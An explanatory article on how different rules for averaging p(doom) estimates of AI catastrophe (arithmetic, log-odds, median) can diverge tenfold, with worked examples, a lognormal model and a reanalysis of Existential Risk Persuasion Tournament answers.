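# Pooling AI catastrophe estimates that span orders of magnitude

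## AI catastrophe estimates and the ways of averaging them

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as jargon around the web forum LessWrong and spread to newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Published estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. In April 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his below 0.01%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his at 99.99%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Two common rules are to average the probabilities directly and to average their log-odds, then convert the result back to a probability. Applied to the same estimates, the two rules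 can give results that differ tenfold or more.

### Public statements in 2026

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The columnist Harford (2026) quotes the post in *The problem with P(doom)* and calls the term "P(doom)" suddenly mainstream. A month earlier, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had given CNN a figure of 10–20%, as Scribner reports, but he also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

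Nikola Jurkovic gave a higher estimate on November 26. He works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. In an open letter to his family, he compared the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" to a coin toss, assuming nobody deliberately and substantially slows frontier AI development. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) gives the full wording.

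Much lower figures came from AI systems. In September the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Each week, four leading AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts. For a catastrophe in which AI is the proximate cause and at least 10% of the world's population dies, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford, who calls the project the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, reports less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure conflicts with the 6% in the launch post, though a different weekly run might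 account for the difference.

It is unclear how much to trust the AI forecasts. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters (people selected for excellent records on short-range questions) on the institute's benchmark. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to less ordinary questions, and a question about a global catastrophe in 2050 is extremely unusual.

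Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, goes further and dismisses all such estimates. Shendruk argues that p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage, since nobody has measured anything, and that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. This is a serious objection to the inputs, but the choice of pooling rule still matters because people publish pooled figures anyway, and two rules can produce very different figures from the same hunches.

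### Event, deadline and condition

A pooling rule needs probabilities for one and the same event. So the forecasters have to agree on what counts as the catastrophe, by when it must happen, and what they are assuming about the world in the meantime. The 2026 statements mostly fail this test against each other:

| Source of the figure | Figure | Event | Deadline | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
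| Hubinger, September | above 10% | death of all humans | about 2036 | none |
| Jurkovic, November | about 50% | humanity destroyed or disempowered | end of 2030 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AIRO, September | 0.47% | AI kills at least 10% of people | end of 2030 | none |
| AIRO, September | 6% | AI kills at least 10% of people | end of 2050 | none |

Hubinger's and Jurkovic's estimates differ in all three respects, so averaging them to get 30% would not give the probability of any defined event. Hubinger's figure is also only a lower bound, and someone would have to replace "more than 10%" with a specific number before averaging it. Jurkovic's and AIRO's estimates share a deadline but cover different outcomes, because humanity could lose control of its future with few deaths. AIRO has a separate question for human disempowerment.

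The word "doom" causes the most confusion about which event is being estimated. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, by the mathematician Gowers (2026), considers only extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who has run large forecasting studies of these risks, separates extinction from "catastrophic risk", the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. AIRO's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. The threshold is far lower in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where a catastrophe can mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above 100 billion dollars, as *Prioritizing risks from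 AI* explains. The MIT study reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas.

Changing the event, the deadline or the assumed conditions can each shift an estimate by more than a factor of ten, even when the respondents stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, but a 62% chance, 31 times as high, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the same date. Moving the deadline for the global catastrophe from 2030 to 2100 raised the median from 0.3% to 5%. For 2030, the median was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

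A conditional estimate can become an unconditional one, but only with more information. Write $D$ for Jurkovic's event and $S$ for a substantial slowdown:

$$P(D) = P(D \mid \text{no } S)\,P(\text{no } S) + P(D \mid S)\,P(S)$$

The coin toss gives only the first factor on the right, P(D | no S), at about 50%. If, for illustration, the chance of a slowdown is 40% and it would cut the risk to 10%, the unconditional risk is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34%.

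Secondary reports easily lose an estimate's conditions, deadline or exact outcome. The Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits the slowdown condition from its headline, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the ten-year deadline from its headline. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which shortens the deadline by about six years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and even the Forecasting Research Institute restates this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Anyone who collects p(doom) figures from secondary reports is probably pooling answers to several different questions.

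Two estimates can contradict each other even when they cover different events and dates. If AI caused human extinction by 2036, it would also have killed at least 10% of people by 2050, so nobody can consistently give extinction by 2036 the higher probability. AIRO's 6% for the broader event by 2050 is therefore consistent only with a probability of at most 6% for extinction by 2036, which Hubinger puts at "more than 10%". The two estimates disagree, but the size of the disagreement can't be calculated from these two numbers. Hubinger's and Jurkovic's estimates can't be compared this way, because Jurkovic's event is broader, which raises his number, but his deadline is earlier, which lowers it.

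Estimates still differ widely when everyone answers the same question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people who disagreed about AI for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group gave 20% and the skeptical group 0.12%, a ratio of almost 170. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the same groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. So some of the published spread comes from the wording of the questions and the rest from genuine disagreement, which is the only part a pooling rule should address.

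### Probability, odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen: $o = p/(1-p)$. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The formula for converting odds back to a probability is $p = o/(1+o)$. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The base doesn't affect any pooled result. In base 10, adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

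| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +0.95 |

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while log-odds have no upper or lower limit. The distance between two forecasts also depends on the scale. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, while forecasts of 10% and 90% differ by 80 points. In base-10 log-odds, the first pair is slightly further apart than the second (2.00 units against 1.91). For small probabilities, odds and probability are nearly equal (1% is odds of 0.0101), so a one-unit change in log-odds is very close to a tenfold change in probability.

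### The arithmetic pool, the geometric pool and the median

In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) poses the general problem of combining forecasts with an example of weather forecasts that disagree. Suppose $n$ forecasters give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for the same event, and all have equal weight.

The arithmetic pool, or linear opinion pool, is the ordinary average:

$$p_A = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

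With one forecaster at 10% and another at 0.1%, it gives (10% + 0.1%)/2 = 5.05%.

The geometric pool, or logarithmic opinion pool, multiplies the odds together, takes the $n$-th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$o_G = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p_G = \frac{o_G}{1+o_G}$$

For the same two forecasters, the odds are 1/9 and 1/999. Their product is 1/8,991, and its square root is about 1/94.8, which corresponds to a probability of 1/95.8, or about 1.04%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. The base-10 log-odds are −0.95 and −3.00, and their average, about −1.98, corresponds to the same odds of 1/94.8.

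The median is the middle answer after sorting. With an even number of answers, it is usually the average of the middle two, so for two forecasters at 0.1% and 10% it equals the arithmetic pool, 5.05%. If a third forecaster gives 1%, the median is 1%, the arithmetic pool is 3.7% and the geometric pool is about 1.03%. If the highest estimate then rises from 10% to 90%, the median stays at 1% because the middle answer hasn't changed, while the arithmetic pool rises to 30.4% and the geometric pool to 4.3%.

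AIRO's four models gave estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The two middle estimates must therefore add up to about 12%, so the arithmetic pool is (1.5 + 12 + 7.5)/4, or about 5.25%. The geometric pool is about 4.5%, however the 12% is split between the middle two. The choice of pooling rule makes little difference when the highest estimate is only five times the lowest.

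### Why the geometric mean uses odds

Skipping the conversion and taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves gives inconsistent answers for an event and its complement. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01}$, about 9.9%. Their probabilities for survival are 1% and 99%, so the geometric mean is again about 9.9%. The pooled probabilities of extinction and survival then add up to about 20%, when they should add up to 100% because one or the other is certain to happen.

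Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem. The two forecasters' odds of extinction are 99 and 1/99, whose geometric mean is 1, or a probability of 50%. Their odds of survival also give 50%. In general, asking about survival instead of extinction inverts every forecaster's odds, which inverts the pooled odds too. Computing the geometric means of the extinction and survival probabilities and dividing each by their sum always gives the same result as pooling the odds. In the example, this is 9.9% divided by 19.9%, which is again 50%.

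Forecasters sometimes use the uncorrected geometric mean of the probabilities. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used it to combine answers of 10%, 10%, 40% and 12% on a third world war into an aggregate of 15%. The same method gives about 81% for no such war, so the two probabilities add up to only about 96%. The geometric pool is 15.5%, less than a percentage point higher than the uncorrected figure. The difference is even smaller when every answer is small. For the pair at 10% and 0.1%, the uncorrected mean is 1.00% and the geometric pool is 1.04%.

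### Why people want a single number

Deciding how much effort to devote to a risk usually involves multiplying the size of the loss by a single probability. Gowers, for example, calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

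## Why the two averages can differ tenfold

Suppose five people estimate the probability of the same AI catastrophe by the same deadline, and their answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 90%. The arithmetic pool is 20.2%, the geometric pool is 1.6% and the median is 1%. The arithmetic pool is about 13 times the geometric pool, although both give the five answers equal weight.

### Five estimates, three pooled figures

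| Estimate | Contribution to the arithmetic pool (percentage points) | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 90% | 18 | 9 to 1 | +0.95 |

The five probabilities add up to 101.11%, and a fifth of that is 20.2%. The person at 90% supplies 18 of those 20.2 points.

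For the geometric pool, multiply the odds, take the fifth root and convert back to a probability:

$$o_G = \left(\frac{1}{9999}\times\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{1}{9}\times 9\right)^{1/5} \approx \frac{1}{63}, \qquad p_G \approx \frac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%$$

Averaging the log-odds gives the same result. They sum to −9.00 and average −1.80, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 63.

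The 10% and 90% answers average to 50% under either rule, so the gap comes entirely from the other three answers. On the probability scale, those three are practically zero, so the arithmetic pool is close to 20%, the average of two answers at 50% and three at 0%. On the log-odds scale, the three small answers average −3 and the other two average 0, which corresponds to 50%. The average of all five is therefore −1.8.

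The median is simply the middle of the five answers, 1%.

### How far one answer can move each pool

Probabilities can't be negative, so if one person in a group of $n$ gives a probability of $p$, the arithmetic pool is at least $p/n$. In the example that floor is 90%/5, or 18%, whatever the other four say. The floor falls as the group grows, but it can still make up most of the pool. If 99 people say 0.01% and one says 90%, the arithmetic pool is 0.91%, about 91 times what nearly everyone answered. The geometric pool is 0.011%.

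Low answers have almost no influence on the arithmetic pool. If the lowest of the five answers drops from 0.01% to one in a billion, the pool falls by 0.002 percentage points.

In the geometric pool, by contrast, cutting one small answer tenfold lowers its log-odds by one unit and the average by $1/n$ units, which divides the pooled odds by $10^{1/n}$. For five people, that factor is 1.58. Going from 0.01% to one in a billion takes five tenfold cuts, which together divide the pooled odds by 10, so the pool falls from 1.6% to 0.16%. Each further tenfold cut divides the odds by 1.58 again, without limit, and an answer of exactly zero would make the pool zero. The effect is smaller in larger groups. In a group of 100, one person would have to cut an answer by 100 orders of magnitude to lower the pooled odds tenfold.

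High answers have a similar effect. If the person at 90% moves to 99%, their odds rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99, and the geometric pool rises from 1.6% to 2.5%. The arithmetic pool rises from 20.2% to 22.0%.

An example with two forecasters shows why some people want a pooling rule to react to very low answers. An outsider who is fairly uncertain about an event gives it 10%, and an insider with privileged information gives it 0.1%. For this pair, which appeared earlier, the arithmetic pool is 5.05% and the geometric pool is 1.04%. If the insider had stronger information and said 0.01% instead, the arithmetic pool would barely change, to 5.005%, while the geometric pool would fall to 0.33%. Anyone who trusts the insider would presumably want the pooled estimate to differ noticeably between the two cases.

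The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* lowers the second forecaster's estimate to one in a trillion. The arithmetic pool stays at 5%, while the geometric pool falls to about one in three million. The essay accepts that ignoring such a difference looks odd, but objects that the tiny number may come from an unreliable source. One bad source among many can move an average of log-odds by any amount but can't move an average of probabilities very far.

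Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, defend the geometric pool's stronger reaction to a low estimate. Their example combines 0.1% with 50%, which gives a geometric pool of about 3% and an arithmetic pool of about 25%. They assume that both experts are calibrated, so events to which an expert gives 0.1% happen 0.1% of the time. An answer of 0.1% then reflects very strong evidence, while an answer of 50% between two outcomes gives no evidence either way.

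The calibration assumption is necessary because one answer can pull the pool so far. In this setting, an algorithm learns over many rounds how much weight to give each expert, and it incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Without calibration, an expert can assign a tiny probability to an outcome that then occurs. The pooled probability is then also tiny, and the penalty can be larger than the algorithm could recover in the remaining rounds. For human extinction, nobody has a track record that would establish calibration at 0.1%, let alone at one in a million.

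A comment under *Average probabilities, not log odds* offers a counterexample to the arithmetic pool. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic pool is 1 in 100, which is high enough to make lottery tickets an excellent investment, while the geometric pool is about 1 in 20 million. A reply applies the same ten numbers to the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people base their estimate of 1 in 100 million on the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. In this case only the tenth estimate is worth using, and no formula that receives only the ten numbers can distinguish it from the lottery case.

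With only five respondents, the choice of whom to ask can matter as much as the choice of rule:

| Respondents | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 20.2% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Without the 0.01% answer | 25.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Without the 1% answer | 25.0% | 1.7% | 5.05% |
| Without the 90% answer | 2.8% | 0.32% | 0.55% |

Removing the 90% estimate divides the arithmetic pool by about seven and the geometric pool by about five. The median is also less stable than people often assume. Removing the middle estimate raises it fivefold, because the estimates on either side, 0.1% and 10%, are far apart.

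### The gap when estimates follow a lognormal distribution

For larger groups, a simple model shows how the gap depends on the spread. Suppose all the probabilities are small and their natural logarithms follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the probabilities themselves follow a lognormal distribution.

For small probabilities the odds are nearly equal to the probabilities, so the geometric pool is approximately $e^{\mu}$. This is also the median. To get the arithmetic pool, write each probability as $e^{\mu+\sigma z}$, where $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and average over $z$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

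$$p_A = \int e^{\mu+\sigma z}\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}\int \frac{e^{-(z-\sigma)^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

The last integral is the area under a bell curve, which is 1. Dividing by the geometric pool leaves

$$\frac{p_A}{p_G} \approx e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

The ratio reaches ten when $\sigma^2 = 2\ln 10$, or $\sigma \approx 2.15$. One order of magnitude is 2.30 natural-log units, so this standard deviation is about 0.93 orders of magnitude. About two thirds of the answers then lie within a factor of 8.6 of the median, which would count as fairly close agreement for p(doom).

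Because the standard deviation enters as a square, the ratio grows very quickly:

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Arithmetic pool divided by geometric pool |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.93 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 1.5 | about 390 |
| 2 | about 40,000 |

In this model, at a standard deviation of 0.93, half of the arithmetic pool comes from the 1.6% of people whose answers are more than 100 times the median. A random panel of 20 people has about a 73% chance of including none of them, so small panels will usually show a smaller gap than the formula predicts, and occasionally a much larger one.

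The formula also fails near the probability ceiling of 1. If the median is 1%, no answer can be more than 100 times as high, so the people who the formula assumes supply half of the arithmetic pool can't exist. A more realistic model puts the normal distribution on the log-odds, which have no ceiling. The next table keeps the standard deviation at 0.93 units and compares the formula with the second model's arithmetic pool, computed by numerical integration.

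| Geometric pool | Arithmetic pool by the formula | Arithmetic pool with normal log-odds | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 100% | 21% | 2.1 |

The formula works well when typical answers are around one in ten thousand, but it is off by a factor of two when they are around 1% and useless when they are around 10%. The arithmetic pool also can't exceed 100%, so its ratio to the geometric pool can't exceed one divided by the geometric pool.

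The five estimates at the start of the section have a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude, for which the formula predicts a ratio of roughly 180, but the actual ratio is 13. The ceiling explains only part of the gap. If all five people divided their answers by 1,000, the ceiling would no longer matter, but the ratio would still be just 21. The rest of the gap arises because five evenly spaced answers lack the long upper tail of a lognormal distribution.

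### Two camps

Opinions about AI risk can form two clusters with few people between them, whereas the lognormal model assumes that most people are in the middle. When there are two clusters, the standard deviation is a poor guide to the gap between the two averages. Suppose half of a group says 0.01% and the other half says 90%. The arithmetic pool is 45% and the geometric pool is 2.9% (odds of $\sqrt{9 \times 1/9999}$, about 0.03), and nobody in the group holds a view close to either number.

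Less extreme camps still produce a large gap. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group gave 20% and the skeptical group 0.12%. If the two groups were equal in size, the arithmetic pool would be 10.1% and the geometric pool 1.7%.

The relative size of the camps matters as well. For camps at 0.01% and 90%:

| Share of people at 90% | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool | Ratio | Median |
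|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 0.031% | about 290 | 0.01% |
| 30% | 27.0% | 0.31% | 88 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 2.9% | 15 | 45.0% |
| 70% | 63.0% | 22.7% | 2.8 | 90% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 74.2% | 1.1 | 90% |

Moving another tenth of the group into the high camp adds 9 percentage points to the arithmetic pool. The same move multiplies the odds in the geometric pool by about 3.1, which changes the pooled probability little while it is far below 1% and a great deal once it is above 10%. The arithmetic pool passes 50% when about 56% of the group is in the high camp, and the geometric pool passes it at about 81%.

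A survey's recruitment can therefore have a large effect on the pooled estimate. If the organizers happen to invite more people from one camp, both pools change, and the geometric pool changes by the larger factor over most of the range. When the high camp's share is 10%, the geometric pool is also very sensitive to the low camp's exact estimate, because that camp has nine tenths of the weight in the average log-odds. With equal camps, a low camp at one in a million instead of 0.01% would lower the geometric pool from 2.9% to 0.3% and leave the arithmetic pool at 45%.

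The median is least stable when the camps are nearly equal. Suppose that in a group of 101 people, 51 say 0.01% and 50 say 90%. If one person switches from 0.01% to 90%, the median rises from 0.01% to 90%, a factor of 9,000. The same switch raises the arithmetic pool from 44.6% to 45.5% and the geometric pool from 2.8% to 3.1%.

If the two camps are the same size, the middle two answers are 0.01% and 90%, so the median is their average, which equals the arithmetic pool. Otherwise the median is the majority camp's answer, however large the minority is. A median of 0.01% could come from a unanimous group or from one in which 49% put the risk at 90%.

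### When the choice hardly matters, and when the gap reverses

If every answer lies between 10% and 90%, the two pools are never more than about 7 percentage points apart, and the arithmetic pool is never more than about 1.3 times the geometric pool, however many people answer. In one of Neyman's examples, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami directly at 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic pool is 35% and the geometric pool is 30.7%. That difference would probably matter less than other concerns to a governor deciding whether to evacuate the city.

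For likely events, the geometric pool can be higher than the arithmetic pool. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combine reports of 30% and 80% into an arithmetic pool of 55% and a geometric pool of 57%. They also prove that with two reports, both pools always fall on the same side of 50%. This isn't always true with three. Reports of 0.01%, 90% and 90% have an arithmetic pool of 60% and a geometric pool of 17%, so the two pools fall on opposite sides of 50%.

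*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) contains a practical example of the reversal. An AI system forecasts the same question several times, and a failed run counts as a forecast of 50%. If four of five runs forecast about 95% and the fifth fails, the arithmetic average drops about 9 points, to 86%, while the log-odds average drops only about 4, to 91%. For an unlikely event, a failed run raises the average instead. Four runs at 5% and one at 50% have an arithmetic average of 14% and a log-odds average of about 9%.

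If the original five people instead estimate the probability that the catastrophe doesn't happen, their answers become 99.99%, 99.9%, 99%, 90% and 10%. The arithmetic pool is then 79.8% and the geometric pool 98.4%. The gap is still 18.7 percentage points, but the larger figure is only 1.2 times the smaller one. The two pools can differ tenfold only when the smaller one is at most 10%.

The arithmetic pool can be higher than the geometric pool even when most of the group gives high answers. In the two-camp table, it is still higher when 90% of the group answers 90%, because an answer of 0.01% lies four units of log-odds from an even chance and an answer of 90% lies less than one. If nine tenths of the group answered 99.99% and the rest answered 10%, the more extreme answers would be on the high side, and the geometric pool would be higher, at 99.97% compared with 91% for the arithmetic pool.

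## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament under each rule

Invented groups of five or a hundred people show how far the pooling rules can diverge, but real answers may follow a different pattern. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a large set of real answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. It closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answers are better evidence of how the rules behave than of what the same people would say today.

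### Four stages of argument

Karger, who helped run the tournament, explains its design in the interview with 80,000 Hours. The organizers spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI-caused catastrophe took up three pages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. At every stage participants explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words in total. Everyone had to forecast extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

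Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organizers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source.

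Despite the money, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The format may have contributed. One participant, commenting under the announcement, recalls that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time the reasoning behind the original forecast had faded from memory. Still, participants had far more opportunity to hear opposing arguments than respondents to an ordinary survey, so ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to explain most of the remaining spread.

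Neither the experts' nor the superforecasters' forecasts show what experts in general believe, because the sample is less representative than its size suggests. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI extinction is common. A comment under the announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

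### The published medians

The organizers' headline figures are group medians. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, it was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

In the interview, Karger describes the 6% as "averaged across all of the experts", while the announcement attributes it to the median expert. He later recalls 6% and 1% as the figures for AI, but they are for all causes combined.

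The median is an understandable choice for these answers because a few people near certainty, or at one in 100 billion, can't move it. Taking the median of the participants' short-run forecasts also improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Many of those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so the result may not hold for questions about extinction.

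A median can also make a group seem to agree more than it does. One commenter on the announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk is only about twice the lower end. That interval measures how precisely the sample locates the median, which depends on how many people answer near the middle. It can be narrow even when the most extreme answers differ by a factor of a billion.

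### Grilo's analysis of the individual answers

To see what the other rules would give, someone has to go back to the individual answers. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, did this for the tournament's questions about extinction by 2100. He first converted each person's probability $p$ for the whole period into a constant annual risk $a$ over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100:

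$$a = 1-(1-p)^{1/78}, \qquad p = 1-(1-a)^{78}$$

An answer of 1% by 2100, for example, becomes an annual risk of about 0.0129%.

There were 163 answers on AI extinction. Grilo excluded seven that were exactly zero, so the averages cover 156. The arithmetic pool is 0.120% a year, the median 0.0129% and the geometric pool 0.00548%. The highest of the three is about 22 times the lowest.

Annual risks this small are hard to interpret, so the next table also gives the risks over the whole period. The two pools in the right-hand column need more than a simple conversion, for reasons explained below.

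| AI extinction, zeros excluded | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer | 0.0000000000128% | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | 0.00000121% | about 1 in a million |
| Geometric pool | 0.00548% | about 0.45% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.120% | between 4.1% and 7.7% |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest answer | 3.19% | 92% |

On the annual scale, the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the 5th. Grilo concludes that a person's optimism or pessimism matters much more than the choice among typical averages. That is true of individual answers, but a reader who has only the pooled figure could still see under half a percent or well above 4%, depending on the average used.

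The constant annual rate only converts units and doesn't describe what participants expected. The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. A constant rate that adds up to 0.38% over 78 years would already produce about 0.039% by the end of 2030, roughly 390 times the median forecast for that date. Most superforecasters evidently thought any danger would come later.

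### Why annual averages don't convert

Putting the arithmetic pool of 0.120% a year through the formula for 78 years gives an 8.9% chance of AI extinction by 2100, which is higher than the chance the average participant saw.

For example, one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 1% and another gives it 92%, which average 46.5%. The equivalent annual risks are 0.0129% and 3.19%, which average 1.60%. Over 78 years, an annual risk of 1.60% comes to about 72%. Converting to annual risks before averaging therefore adds about 25 percentage points, even though neither person's opinion has changed.

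The discrepancy arises because the conversion from annual to whole-period risk is not linear. At low annual risks, the whole-period risk is almost 78 times as large. At 3.19% a year, multiplying by 78 would give 249%, but the true figure is 92%, because humanity can only go extinct once. A high answer therefore makes up a much larger share of an average of annual risks than of an average of whole-period risks. Because $1-(1-a)^{78}$ is a concave function of $a$, the average of the converted values is at most the conversion of the average (Jensen's inequality).

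Suppose one of the two people is right about the annual risk, and each is equally likely to be. If humanity is still here at the start of 2100, the person who gave 3.19% a year looks much less credible, since humanity had only about an 8% chance of surviving that long at that rate. By then the weight on the high rate should have fallen from 50% to about 8%. Using an annual risk of 1.60% throughout is an error because it keeps that weight at 50% for all 78 years.

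For the XPT, 8.9% is therefore an upper limit on the arithmetic pool by 2100. The other statistics narrow the range. Half of the 156 answers are at or below the median, eight are at or above the 95th percentile, and one is at the maximum. The average whole-period risk is at most 7.7%, if the answers are as equal as these facts and the annual mean allow, and at least 4.1%, if as much of the annual total as possible comes from a few very high answers. Reporting 8.9% would overstate the average by at least a seventh and perhaps by more than half.

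The geometric pool also changes with the units, but in the opposite direction. For the two people at 1% and 92%, pooling the whole-period odds gives 25%, while pooling the annual odds and then converting gives 15%. To find the effect on the XPT answers, write $\lambda = -78\ln(1-a)$. The odds of extinction over the whole period are then $e^{\lambda}-1$, and their logarithm is

$$\ln(e^{\lambda}-1) \approx \ln\lambda + \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{\lambda^2}{24}$$

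Averaging the first term gives 0.43%, practically the same result as converting the annual geometric pool. The other two terms are negligible for most participants because their $\lambda$ is tiny. Averaged over all 156 answers, these terms raise the pooled odds by only 5% or 6%, which brings the pooled probability to about 0.45%.

The median is the same person's answer in either unit, because converting annual risk to risk by 2100 never changes the order of the answers. The median of 0.0129% a year therefore becomes 1.0% by 2100.

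The arithmetic pool is therefore about 9 to 17 times the geometric pool on the question participants answered. The ratio of 22 is correct for annual risks, but part of it comes from the change of units. A pooled probability for 2100 should be calculated directly from the probabilities for 2100.

### Why the gap is not in the thousands

A ratio of 22 is surprisingly small for answers that vary this widely. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution are 3.29 standard deviations apart. Here they differ by a factor of 489,000, or 5.69 orders of magnitude, so the standard deviation would be 1.73 orders of magnitude. The lognormal formula then predicts a ratio of about 2,800, and multiplying the median by that would give an arithmetic pool of 36% a year. The formula again ignores the ceiling on probabilities. Half of the predicted pool would have to come from answers more than seven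 million times the median, which is well above 100%.

The shape of the distribution also matters, because most of the spread lies below the median, where it has almost no effect on the arithmetic pool. On the annual scale, the 95th percentile is 46 times the median, but the median is more than 10,000 times the 5th percentile. If the upper half alone determined the standard deviation, the formula would predict an arithmetic pool about 15 times the median. The actual ratio is 9.3, so this prediction is at least the right order of magnitude.

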